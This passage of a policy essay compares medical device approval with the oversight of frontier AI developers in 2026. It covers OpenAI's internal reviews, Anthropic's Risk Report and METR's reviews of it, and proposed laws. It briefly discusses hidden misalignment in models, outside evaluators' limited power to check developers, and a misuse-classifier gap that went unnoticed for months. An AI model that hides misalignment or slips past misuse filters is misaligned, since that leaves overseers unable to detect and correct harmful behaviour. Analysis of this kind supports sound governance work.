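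Delays of weeks may be tolerable, since developers already impose some on themselves. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). But OpenAI argues for shared rules because a company that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals.

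The worry about large companies is harder to answer. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best with a small number of firms that can afford compliance departments, but critics object to those same conditions. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, would apply the rules only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and spare startups (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). That would protect small companies from the cost, but it wouldn't stop the few regulated companies from shaping the rules, especially as they know far more about the models than any regulator does.

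Companies respond to differences in regulation between countries. The American makers of IDx-DR and EyeArt, for example, sold in Europe first. But competition doesn't always lower standards. Carpenter and Ezell describe how Europe, which once regulated drugs less strictly than the United States, moved toward the American standard. They still think common rules matter more for AI than for drugs, because a dangerous model in one country can harm people in others.

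Libertarian critics of licensing prefer to rely on lawsuits and self-regulation. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* argues that companies have already broken voluntary commitments. Lawsuits also require someone to trace an injury to the product, which patients can rarely do when imaging software misses a tumor. Carpenter and Ezell note that approval, liability and self-regulation coexist in medicine.

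Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for licensing frontier AI may not exist yet, and that governments could learn from lighter rules first. US drug law developed this way. In 1906 the government gained only the power to inspect drugs and remove them after they went on sale. It began to require review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, both times after a crisis. Carpenter and Ezell concede that the weakness of this approach for AI is that the first severe harm may be hard to recover from.

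### Who decides in late 2026

OpenAI reviews its models in stages similar to those of medical review, but without an outside reviewer. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). It also introduced an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and required Astra to undergo it before wider use by staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a review each time a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. These steps resemble the phases of drug trials, and the first review comes earlier than FDA's review of most imaging software.

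OpenAI has also begun writing safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, as an application to the FDA does. But OpenAI both writes the argument and decides whether it is good enough, so the nearest medical parallel is self-declaration for Class I devices under the old European rules.

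Anthropic has added outside review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues through numbered claims that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low. METR has reviewed parts of the company's reports:

- In May, METR found that the previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.
- In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They did not think that Anthropic's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.
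- In November, with much more access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

METR could only publish its opinion, whereas an FDA reviewer who found a gap like the one in the February report could put the application on hold, and a European notified body can withhold a certificate.

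In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators such as METR continuing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, responds that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR's critical reviews are some evidence that it can judge independently, but Gyges is right about its lack of authority. By Carpenter and Ezell's count, US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and banks can't dismiss them.

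Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of verification is premature because companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to prove or disprove. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Such publication has been useful in medical imaging, where outside researchers used FDA's public summaries of software to find which products had no reported clinical study.

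Some of the reasoning in these reviews resembles a 510(k), with earlier models as the predicates. Anthropic claims, for example, that its experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. METR was likewise reassured that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend. Such comparisons are weaker for frontier models because developers usually build a new model to do things the old one couldn't. Anthropic lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale as a limitation of its report.

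State laws mostly build on the companies' own documents. Lehane says OpenAI has supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* matches its internal process to California law and the EU AI Act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, notes that legislation increasingly uses these documents to hold companies to account. Another California bill, SB 813, had passed the legislature by September 2026 and would have the state designate independent organizations to assess AI risks. This is closer to the notified body system, but Lehane would leave it to Congress to require such assessments.

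In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before deployment. The bill set no standard for passing the tests, so it stopped short of approval regulation. Lehane, writing in September 2026, called for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. In November, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds. The proposal did not specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Unless a reviewer could refuse approval, this too would be self-certification, though to a common standard.

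### What carries over from imaging

The older mammography software passed FDA's strictest review on the wrong kind of evidence, and a license for frontier models could fail in the same way if it depended on benchmark scores. To judge misuse, for example, a regulator would want to compare what a novice can do with and without the model, just as a reader study compares how well radiologists read scans with and without the software.

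A license that treated every change to a model as a new product could leave a known flaw in place while the developer waited for permission to fix it. Europe's transition rules similarly discouraged makers of imaging AI from improving old products. A change control plan would suit routine fixes but not a much more capable model, because the developer can't specify in advance how to test abilities that nobody has seen.

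Incident reporting would probably catch break-ins, like the one at Hugging Face, better than failures with no obvious event to report. In August, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for misuse, which it had overlooked for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse as a result. As with a missed tumor, no obvious event had revealed the problem. Developers that host their own models do have one advantage over makers of imaging software, because they can search their logs for a problem without waiting for a hospital to link scans to later diagnoses. Lehane says OpenAI is still working out which incidents companies should have to report, and China's device regulator faces the same question about missed findings.

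The imaging record is a much weaker guide to how much uncertainty a regulator should accept before release. Researchers could eventually count the extra callbacks that the older mammography software caused, and clinics could have stopped using it. Measuring harm after release and withdrawing the product if necessary might also work for a chatbot that sometimes gives bad medical advice. It would not work for a model that helped someone release a pathogen, because shutting off the model would not undo the outbreak.
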